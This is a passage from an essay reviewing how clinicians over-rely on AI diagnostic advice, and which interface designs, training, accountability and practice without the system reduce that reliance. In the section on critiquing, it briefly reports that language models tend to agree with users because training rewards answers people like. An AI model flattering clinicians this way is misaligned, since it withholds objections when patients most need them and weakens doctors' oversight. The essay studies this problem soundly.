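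This uncertainty matters because most real systems are right far more than half the time. Suppose people who read the advice first decide correctly 40 percent of the time when it is misleading and 70 percent of the time when it is correct. With Yan's odds ratios, judging before reading the advice would raise accuracy to 56 percent when the advice is misleading and lower it to about 66 percent when the advice is correct. If that loss is real, judging first improves decisions overall only when the system is wrong more than about one time in five. If there is no loss, judging first helps with any system that makes mistakes.

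A trial in which the AI's advice was mostly good found no benefit from having physicians judge cases before seeing that advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to work with them. Physicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82 percent when they judged first, and 75 percent with only ordinary reference sources. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The model scored about 87 percent by itself, so the physicians who saw its analysis first were usually seeing good answers.

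Having physicians judge first can also compromise the software's independence. In Everett's trial, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent in 29 matching cases where the model went first. Instructions to disregard the physician's answers did not reliably prevent this. A physician who took the agreement as confirmation would partly be relying on their own opinion. The remedy is to have the software analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and to hide the result until the physician has finished.

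Doctors may not like recording a provisional diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists who did this agreed with the AI less often and found it less helpful. A hospital that judged the workflow by staff satisfaction might therefore abandon it even if it caught errors. But patients seem to prefer it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about medical consultations were averse to diagnostic AI, but not when the physician had formed an independent assessment before looking at its output.

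### Commenting on the doctor's plan

With a critiquing system, the doctor enters a diagnosis and an intended plan along with the patient's data, and the program comments on the plan, either agreeing with it or suggesting alternatives. Van der Lei (1991) explains in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* that most medical programs of the time worked as consultants, producing advice from the patient's data alone.

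Suppose a doctor wants to give a beta blocker, a common type of blood-pressure drug, to a patient with asthma. A consulting program might simply name a different drug. With a critiquing program, the doctor would see a warning that beta blockers can narrow the airways and a suggestion to consider something else. The doctor can then judge whether the objection applies to this patient.

Perry Miller developed this approach in the 1980s with ATTENDING, a program that commented on plans for anaesthesia. A grant summary on Grantome describes its successors. VQ-ATTENDING critiqued ventilator settings, HT-ATTENDING critiqued drug treatment for high blood pressure, and ESSENTIAL-ATTENDING was a toolkit for building similar programs in other areas of medicine.

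The obvious drawback is that somebody has to type in the plan. Van der Lei's program, HyperCritic, avoided this by using family doctors' electronic records to critique their treatment of high blood pressure, without requiring further input. But a reviewer has to work out what the doctor was trying to achieve to criticise a treatment fairly, and the record may not include that. If a doctor lowered a dose because the patient felt dizzy but didn't record the reason, the program could wrongly report that the patient was getting too little of the drug.

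Critiquing also changes what a busy doctor finds easiest to do. When an ordinary recommendation is already on the screen, the easiest response is often to accept it, whereas after a critique it is to carry on with one's own plan. This protects against bad advice but makes good advice easier to ignore. The assistant in the Kenyan trial worked this way, and clinical officers seldom followed its sound advice in full. Critiquing is therefore better suited to clinicians whose own plans are usually good.

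Language models can be used to critique almost any plan. Everett and colleagues tested a system in which the doctor and the model each analysed a case. The system could then show where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and give the evidence for and against each diagnosis. When physicians judged first, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Some of the improvement may have come simply from physicians looking at the case a second time.

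A third of these physicians typed nothing to the model beyond what the task required, but all of them changed at least one answer after reading its output. A critique can evidently influence a doctor who never questions it. Language models also tend to agree with users, which Everett and colleagues link to training that rewards answers people like. This is a serious weakness in a critic, because the model may not object when a doctor most needs it to.

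### Giving evidence without a recommendation

Some systems describe the case and leave the user to decide what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this approach with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. They read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline about men having a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion. A biased AI swayed both groups when it recommended what to do, but participants kept to their original judgement when it only flagged a risk of violence.

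A flag interrupts deference by presenting facts without recommending an action, so the user has to decide what to do. But a correct flag may also have less influence than a correct recommendation.

A recommendation can alter people's judgement without causing more mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared recommendations with a hypothesis-driven design, in which the software helps users weigh the evidence for possible answers. In an experiment with 290 people, participants performed equally well with both designs, but those who received recommendations required less evidence to reach a conclusion. Experts were just as susceptible to this effect as novices.

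Software can change how much evidence doctors require for a diagnosis without changing their accuracy, so a hospital that measures only accuracy would not notice. Suppose two doctors each diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly. One misses ten sick patients and wrongly diagnoses ten healthy ones. The other requires less evidence, so misses only four sick patients but wrongly diagnoses 16 healthy ones. Requiring less evidence may be better when deciding whether to treat sepsis but worse when deciding whether to perform a risky operation.

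Leaving out the recommendation doesn't guarantee that users will think for themselves. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes how clinicians used different kinds of AI information in complex cases. One clinician was given only the predicted risk with and without a diuretic, but read the comparison as advice, concluding, "I guess they say that giving diuretics is the way to go." Others received explicit treatment plans and adapted them, for instance when a plan was more aggressive than their usual practice.

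### Pauses and questions

Cognitive forcing designs make users think before they can proceed. Medicine and aviation used them long before AI, as checklists and as rules requiring doctors to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs for AI advice with 199 people. The designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask to see it. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with two that just displayed the suggestion and an explanation.

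On average, the designs most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. But a hospital would presumably most want to help the staff who are least inclined to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people also tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

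Newer results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which three forcing designs failed to help 373 people who received biased AI advice about mental health emergencies. This may be because a pause gives people time but no new information. Another 30 seconds with a call summary won't help if nothing in it shows that the advice is biased.

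Ghosh and colleagues tested questions instead of pauses. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three with planted errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

People who examined assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, which got no question. The abstract's conclusion that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, the assumptions group even had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. The paper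 calls this consistent with the unadjusted results, which point in the opposite direction, so one of the two analyses may contain an error.

Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not help them catch significantly more errors. In separate interviews with 12 people, however, the questions led several who had gone straight to the draft to go back to the plan and the original material. A question probably works best when it directs the user to something that could reveal the mistake. For example, "Which blood result supports this diagnosis?" may help more than "Are you sure?", which doesn't direct the user to any evidence.

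Badly designed prompts can make users less likely to question a recommendation. *Who Does What* notes that some researchers have found cognitive forcing can increase automation bias, and it warns about alert fatigue among physicians. A doctor who sees the same question 40 times a day can learn to answer it without thinking.

### A traffic light based on three language models

A confidence signal is meant to avoid this by showing users which cases need a closer look. In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a trial of such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The participants were 72 physicians trained to use language models. Each assessed six written cases and could read recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

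The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Next to each recommendation they saw a numerical rating and a traffic light. To produce these, the researchers had three language models rate their confidence in the recommendation and took the average. The registered protocol for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* sets out the colours:

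| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100 percent |
| Green | 100 percent |

An average reaches 100 percent only if all three models are completely confident, so a green light should be rare. Even with a green light, the screen displayed a standard safety warning.

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the treatment group's reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be very small or quite large. In the same team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which used an older model, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points.

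The 7.6-point gain, like the 14 points, is an average over a set of cases, half of which contained errors. If the whole gain came from those cases, the average gain with a system that was wrong in one case out of 20 would be only about 0.8 points, and any harm from red lights on correct advice would reduce it further. The physicians also received both cues together, so the result does not show whether the light did more than the reminder about accuracy.

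The light may have restored the physicians' own judgement, or it may have given them a second authority to defer to. A red light casts doubt on the recommendation without naming a better diagnosis, so physicians still have some work to do. But they may take a green light, which requires no further work, as a reason to stop thinking.

Following a second authority could still help. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and the light turns red for 7 of those 10 and for 18 of the 90 correct recommendations. A doctor who carefully checks only the 25 red cases could catch seven errors, while checking 25 at random would catch two or three. But three errors remain among the other 75 cases, and the doctor now has less reason to look for them.

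The light may also work less well outside the trial. GPT-5.1 supplied the advice and was also one of the three models that rated it, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the researchers had planted the errors, all three were rating advice that GPT-5.1 would probably not have given by itself. They would be less likely to detect a natural mistake that GPT-5.1 was inclined to repeat, or one that all three had learned from similar training data, so the light could be green when the advice was wrong.

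Researchers could test the light's effect by deliberately showing the wrong colour in some cases. If a green light makes physicians accept more wrong advice than they would with no light, they are deferring to it. If they reject wrong advice just as often whatever the colour, the interface has made them more careful in general. Recording their opinions at each stage would also help. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants make a prediction and state their confidence, read advice from one or more AIs, and then predict again. Adding the light as a separate stage would show how much it changed physicians' opinions beyond the effect of the recommendation.

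A range is a simpler way to signal confidence. A risk of 40 percent with a range of 38 to 42 deserves more weight than one with a range of 10 to 70, but the two look identical if the screen shows only 40 percent. A trial registered by UCSF is designed to test whether such ranges help clinicians diagnose patients with chest pain or breathlessness.

### When explanations help and when they only persuade

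A confidence signal shows the user that something may be wrong, and an explanation can show what, but only if the user checks it. *AI Watchdog* cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Participants had to find the way out of a maze. If the software draws a route, checking whether it crosses a wall is much easier than solving a large maze. If the explanation is as hard to follow as the maze, people have little reason to check it instead of accepting the answer.

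Medical explanations also vary in how easily a doctor can check them. A box around a possible growth on a scan shows the doctor where to look, while "The overall clinical picture suggests sepsis" may sound convincing but gives the doctor nothing to check.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each of 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans and a short description. A control group had no AI, and three other groups saw GPT-4's output in different formats. One group saw little more than a diagnosis, another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, and the third saw a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's real mistakes in place.

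| Format | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 2.5 points (not significant) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The figures cover only cases where the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong. For the ranked list, they refer to the top diagnosis.

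Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time whether it came with detailed reasoning or almost none. GPT-4 was also right more often when it explained its steps, in 80 percent of cases compared with 75 percent when it did not. Among cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format, the format made no significant difference. That comparison leaves out many of the informative cases, though, and another analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured the step-by-step format. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this format can lead to better decisions, but it only weakly supports the claim that the format helps doctors reject bad advice.

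The radiologists don't seem to have checked the reasoning very closely. When the step-by-step output gave the right diagnosis but a wrong explanation, they still followed it 94 percent of the time. They may have recognised from the scan that the diagnosis was correct and ignored the explanation. That would be sensible, but it would mean the explanation did little to help them judge the answer.

The result for the ranked list is surprising because considering several diagnoses is standard medical practice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so asking them which they preferred would not have revealed the problem.

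Other reviews report similar difficulties with explanations. *Who Does What* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

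An explanation is most likely to help when it includes a specific claim that the doctor can quickly check against independent evidence. In Everett's trial, the model's justification for its analysis included the claim that a patient had a fever. A physician looked at the recorded temperature, 99.6°F, and pointed out that this was not a fever. The model's reply acknowledged the mistake. If the justification had been only that the patient's condition was consistent with infection, it would not have contained an error the physician could find this way.

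Even an accurate explanation may not give the real basis for a recommendation. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) suggests a more direct check: remove a test result from the patient's chart and see whether the system's decision changes. If the explanation for a pneumonia diagnosis cites the chest scan, but the diagnosis stays the same without the scan, the doctor should not treat it as a second reading of that scan.

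### Defeaters

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, think that current explanation methods are not good enough to rely on, and propose giving users specific reasons for doubt. Philosophers call information that weakens the case for a belief a defeater. For example, someone who sees a wall that looks red has reason to believe it is red, but has much less reason to once they learn that a red lamp is shining on it.

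Other equipment already provides such warnings. Buijsman and colleagues point out that radiologists can see when a patient has not held their breath during an MRI scan, and know that the images will be unreliable. Pilots learn what to do when particular indicators light up. Users of an AI system usually get no comparable sign that it is working outside the conditions it can handle.

Buijsman and colleagues describe two kinds of defeater. An undermining defeater gives the user a reason to doubt that the system is reliable in this case. For example, software could warn the doctor when a patient is very unlike those in the system's training data. An undercutting defeater, which philosophers more often call a rebutting defeater, supports a different conclusion. Their example is NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. It counts all the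 painkillers a person has bought, including those for a sick pet. A second program could show the doctor that the prescriptions came from a vet, so the doctor would know the high score had an innocent explanation.

Unlike a red traffic light, which shows only that some models are uncertain, these warnings give a reason the user can assess. For example, a doctor who reads that the system's training data included few patients on dialysis knows why its usual accuracy may not apply to a dialysis patient. As the earlier calculations showed, this can be enough to make overruling the system sensible.

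Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that empirical evidence for their proposal is still lacking. The main practical difficulty is deciding when a patient is unusual enough for a warning. Most hospital patients are unusual in some respect, and if half of all recommendations came with a warning, staff would soon stop reading the warnings. If only extreme cases triggered a warning, many errors would come without one. The system can also be wrong about a patient who looks familiar, and the lack of a warning might then reassure the doctor, just as the lack of a sepsis alert does.

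### Making refusal a real option

A doctor who notices an error still has to be able to act on it. The easiest change is to make refusing a recommendation take no more effort than accepting it. A hospital could still ask for a brief reason for either choice, perhaps from a short menu. With 50 recommendations a shift and 15 seconds for each reason, this would take about 12 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for the written explanations in the earlier example. By asking about both choices, the hospital would also learn why staff accept recommendations, which it can't learn from a record of overrides alone. It could save more time by asking about only a random sample of decisions.

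Making a recommendation as easy to reject as to accept on screen is not enough if rejecting it has consequences elsewhere. Buijsman and colleagues report that NarxCare labels doctors who prescribe more than it advises as overprescribers, and that these doctors risk losing their licence or even being prosecuted.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* describes Decision2Care, a system whose decision record is meant to help doctors refuse its recommendations. At each stage, the system records the evidence available at the time and the probability it gave each option. The doctor can approve, modify or reject the proposed order. If the diagnosis later turns out to be wrong, reviewers can use the record to find where the mistake arose. This could protect a doctor who had a good reason to disagree. But the researchers tested the system only on past cases, so we don't yet know whether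 doctors would read the record or change their decisions because of it.

The screen could also name the people responsible for the decision, in line with Friedman and Millett's recommendation, although their interviews did not test such a design. A name might keep users from thinking that the computer has decided. But the hospital might display only the doctor's name, which would make the doctor a moral crumple zone. According to *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, the American Medical Association has proposed that developers, hospitals and clinicians share responsibility. To reflect this, a sepsis alert could name both the clinician responsible for the patient and the person who can change the alert's threshold, so that a nurse who thought the threshold was wrong would know whom to call.

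Some disagreements between a doctor and the system need a second doctor. A button could send the case to one while hiding the system's recommendation and the first doctor's opinion, so that neither influences the answer. This would put Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement into practice while avoiding some of the shared errors that weaken it. It would also take staff time, and at night there may be nobody to ask, so a hospital that offers this option should check how long the answers take.

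Another arrangement removes the need to overrule anything. Buijsman and colleagues describe a breast-screening study by Dembrower and colleagues in which a radiologist and an AI system read the images independently, and the woman went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. This found more cancers than the usual two radiologists and saved work. If the radiologist and the AI each missed 20 percent of cancers and their errors were independent, together they would miss only 4 percent. But the approach works best when a false alarm leads only to another test. It would be dangerous to give a patient a toxic drug whenever either the doctor or the software recommended it.

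Some interfaces offer choices that give the user no real control. *If I Had All the Time in the World* describes an experiment with a fantasy baseball game in which some participants believed they had customised the software's recommendations. These participants were more likely to follow the recommendations, whether or not they were accurate. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues suggested that people can feel responsible for an outcome they could not have changed. Settings and buttons may therefore make users defer more, even though they seem to do the opposite.

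A screen whose only button says "approve" gives the doctor no meaningful choice, because the only alternative to the system's plan is to do nothing, which may leave the patient untreated. Adding a "reject" button changes little if it only closes the window. The doctor needs to be able to order a different treatment from the same screen, with about the same effort, and the order has to take effect. Before buying a system, a hospital can test this by giving staff several cases with plainly wrong recommendations and timing how long they take to get the patient the right treatment.

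## Training, accountability and the upkeep of skill

A doctor who can reject a system's recommendations still needs to know that the system makes mistakes, recognise them, and be confident enough to overrule it. A new doctor may know that a sepsis alert is often wrong but not know which patients it is wrong about. An experienced officer may read the situation correctly and say nothing, as the captain of the USS Sides did. A lecture can teach people that the system makes mistakes, but recognising them takes practice, and well-founded confidence requires some evidence of having been right before.

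### What a course on AI can teach

The physicians in Qazi's trial had the knowledge from their 20-hour course, but they still did worse when the advice was wrong. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the course had to include hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content. Such practice doesn't necessarily require anyone to find a wrong diagnosis that looks right.

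Qazi's trial had no untrained group, but an older experiment compared different kinds of instruction. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes 144 students who flew simulated flights, alone or in pairs. An automated aid announced events and gave instructions for handling them. It gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. The students knew the aid was imperfect and that their gauges and map were always right.

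| What the students heard in training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| People tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids, and checking prevents them | 2.59 |

Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either of the other groups, but missed just as many unannounced events. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference to either error, and neither did adding a second crew member.

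Describing a specific mistake evidently works better than telling people to be careful. But the best-trained students still followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions, though they only had to look at a gauge they knew was accurate. A doctor checking a diagnosis has no such gauge. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's results fit that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, but training did reduce one of the two errors by about a third.

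Courses about AI may also be too narrow. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, and it suggests teaching doctors to check all advice.

### Practice with a system that fails

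Someone who has only heard that a system can fail may behave differently from someone who has seen it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, a diagnostic aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair.

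All the students first learned to find faults by hand. They then heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis:

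| | Students who had only heard a warning | Students who had met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The students who had only heard a warning caught up after a single real failure. The groups were small, but the difference between them at the first missed fault was too large to attribute to chance. On a ward, that first failure could kill a patient, so it is much better for staff to experience it in a simulation.

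Experiencing missed alarms did not protect the students against a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, who exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when the aid indicated no fault. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed, which is sensible, but it means training has to cover each function separately. Nurses who use a sepsis alert would need to practise with both patients it misses and patients it wrongly flags.

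Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had already been checking more carefully while the aid was reliable. They had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who accepted the diagnosis. But about a fifth of those who accepted it, three or four people, had called up every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. They either didn't understand what they saw or trusted the aid more than themselves. More practice in reading the displays might help with the first problem, but probably not the second.

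Medical teachers are starting to propose similar exercises. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and a pause whenever the advice conflicts with what the doctor finds at the bedside. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the limits of AI and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. The students had not yet worked on wards, so the pilot can't show whether such exercises help doctors catch errors there.

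Breast screening would be a good place to test whether readers benefit from practice on cancers that the AI misses. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. A trial could give some readers practice with such cases and measure how much smaller this drop becomes. It should also count how often they reject correct prompts afterwards, because a trainee who sees three errors in six cases may conclude that the system is wrong half the time.

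### Clinical skill and confidence

Ordinary professional training seems to help people notice AI errors, even when the training doesn't cover AI. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 percent among radiography students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers. The radiographers also trusted AI less, so their greater skill may not explain the whole difference. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the odds of showing automation bias were less than a tenth as high for more advanced radiology residents as for junior ones. But only 20 residents took part, and an effect this large may well shrink in a bigger study.

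Confidence is harder to teach. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes evidence that people rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but also that long familiarity with a technology can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept wrong information. Simply encouraging doctors to trust themselves would be a mistake, because some would overrule good advice more often. A doctor's confidence should depend on how often their past overrides were right, which most doctors don't know.

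### What people have to answer for

Holding people accountable doesn't add to their knowledge or skill, but it may give them a reason to look for errors they could already find. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 undergraduates used an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less accurate aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among participants held accountable.

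Making people accountable worked less well with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on airline pilots in a simulator, perhaps because the pilots already expected to answer for how they flew. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, since conscientious people may be more inclined to both.

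*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock of research on accountability between people. In that research, accountability usually helped most when people learned before deciding that they would have to justify themselves, and did not know what their audience thought. People who don't know which answer will please their audience can best prepare by thinking the question through.

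People who know which answer their evaluator prefers can simply give it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but that anticipating what a third party prefers can make decisions worse. An employer that rewards agreement with the software lets employees know in advance which answer it prefers. UnitedHealth's alleged target for keeping to the algorithm's projections would be an example.

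A manager who holds staff accountable for agreeing with the system, rather than for accuracy, would prefer an employee who accepts every recommendation to one who catches some of the system's errors. That gives staff no reason to look for errors, but none of these experiments tested accountability for agreement, so its effect on errors is an inference.

Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most of the experiments were short. In Wilkins's own study, 40 people played a computer simulation without a supervisor. Those who expected an interview afterwards played differently from those who believed nobody was collecting data. This suggests that a later review can affect decisions even if no supervisor is present, although the two groups also had different ideas about whether their play mattered.

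### Deskilling after AI in colonoscopy

Doctors who have the skill to catch a system's errors may lose it by relying on the system. The main direct evidence of this comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had begun using software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The study included only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

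According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

Nobody had assigned doctors or patients at random, so something else could have caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods. For instance, if doctors used the software mainly for patients who seemed likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer growths to find. Detection may also vary with the season, or it may already have been falling. Three months is too short to show whether any loss would last.

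The figures also don't show that the doctors had become less able to find adenomas. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the software doing part of the work. That would be just as bad for a patient whose adenoma was missed, but reminding doctors to slow down might fix it, whereas lost skill would require retraining.

Even if the software did cause the fall, using it could still benefit patients overall. In the trial of 685 patients, it raised detection by 14.4 points. At face value, a hospital would raise its overall detection rate if it used the software in more than about 30 percent of colonoscopies. With the smaller gain of 8.8 points from another trial that Sánchez cites, the threshold would be about 40 percent. These estimates combine results from different places and assume that a doctor whose own searching has deteriorated benefits from the software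 as much as the doctors in the trials did. That may be too optimistic, because such a doctor would also be worse at finding the growths that the software misses.

Newer research has added little. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no other direct study of unaided performance after exposure to AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, found that researchers rarely mentioned deskilling and had not systematically followed clinicians forward in time to measure it.

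Some software may instead improve its users' skills. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, which, like the assistant in the Kenyan trial, marks serious concerns in red. During the study, the share of visits in which its first assessment was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who received its feedback, and stayed between 45 and 50 percent among those who did not. The clinicians who received feedback seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. However, the software made these assessments, so they may partly have learned to write notes that it would not mark red, and nobody tested how they performed after losing access to it.

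The difference from colonoscopy may arise because clinicians using AI Consult did the work first and then got feedback on what they had entered, so they kept practising. The colonoscopy software searched at the same time as the doctor, who could let it do more of the searching.

Health leaders disagree about how much deskilling matters. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health, who says that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" and asks which skills clinicians need to keep. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at MetroHealth, recalls fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not be able to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery.

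Chehade's example shows that some skills can safely disappear, but it applies less well to decision support. A keyhole surgeon doesn't need skill in open surgery to judge whether advice from the keyhole instruments is good, but a doctor who is supposed to catch the software's wrong diagnoses needs to be able to diagnose, even when the software seems to be working perfectly.

### Working without the system

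Hospitals have begun adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to Dyrda (2026) in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. Trainees are a special concern because they may never learn skills that their teachers risk losing.

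A more direct approach is to have doctors work without the software at regular intervals. The closest evidence comes from research on automation outside medicine. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, it is well established that people monitor an automated task less closely over time, and that occasionally giving them back control can prevent this. But that research measured attention during a task, and an attentive doctor can still be out of practice. Sánchez proposes that hospitals audit how well clinicians perform unaided, but thinks the idea still needs testing.

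Unaided sessions with real patients can leave disease undetected. If using the software helps doctors find adenomas in 14 more patients out of every 100, switching it off for 100 colonoscopies would leave about 14 people with growths that could have been found. In specialties that work from stored images, hospitals can avoid this by having doctors practise on old scans or read each new scan before seeing the AI's result.

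Old scans would also make it easier to measure an individual doctor's skill. A doctor who normally finds adenomas in 28 percent of patients might by chance find them in anywhere from about 16 to 40 percent of a batch of 50, so a real fall of 6 points could not be told apart from chance. Fewer scans are enough if every doctor reads the same set, which can include as many difficult cases as the hospital likes.

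A hospital could test whether unaided practice works by randomly assigning half of its radiologists to a monthly session without the AI and comparing the two groups after a year. It would need to test the radiologists without the AI and also with AI output that contains planted errors, since practice might preserve their skill without making them more willing to overrule the software.

### Reviewing acceptances as well as overrides

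Daily work teaches users little about a system's mistakes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the sepsis model that Sánchez describes before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88 percent of its alerts were false. Nurses could see the false alarms, but a missed case produced no alert, and each nurse cared for only a few patients at a time.

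A hospital can provide the missing feedback by reviewing past decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Reviewers can then look for cases where a clinician gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and cases where the AI corrected a mistake.

Reviewing only the overrides would be misleading. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. A doctor overrules 40 recommendations and is right in 20 of those cases. From those 40 cases alone, the doctor might conclude that they should overrule the system less often. Only a review that also covers the 960 accepted recommendations would find the other 30 errors and show that the doctor's problem is choosing which recommendations to overrule.

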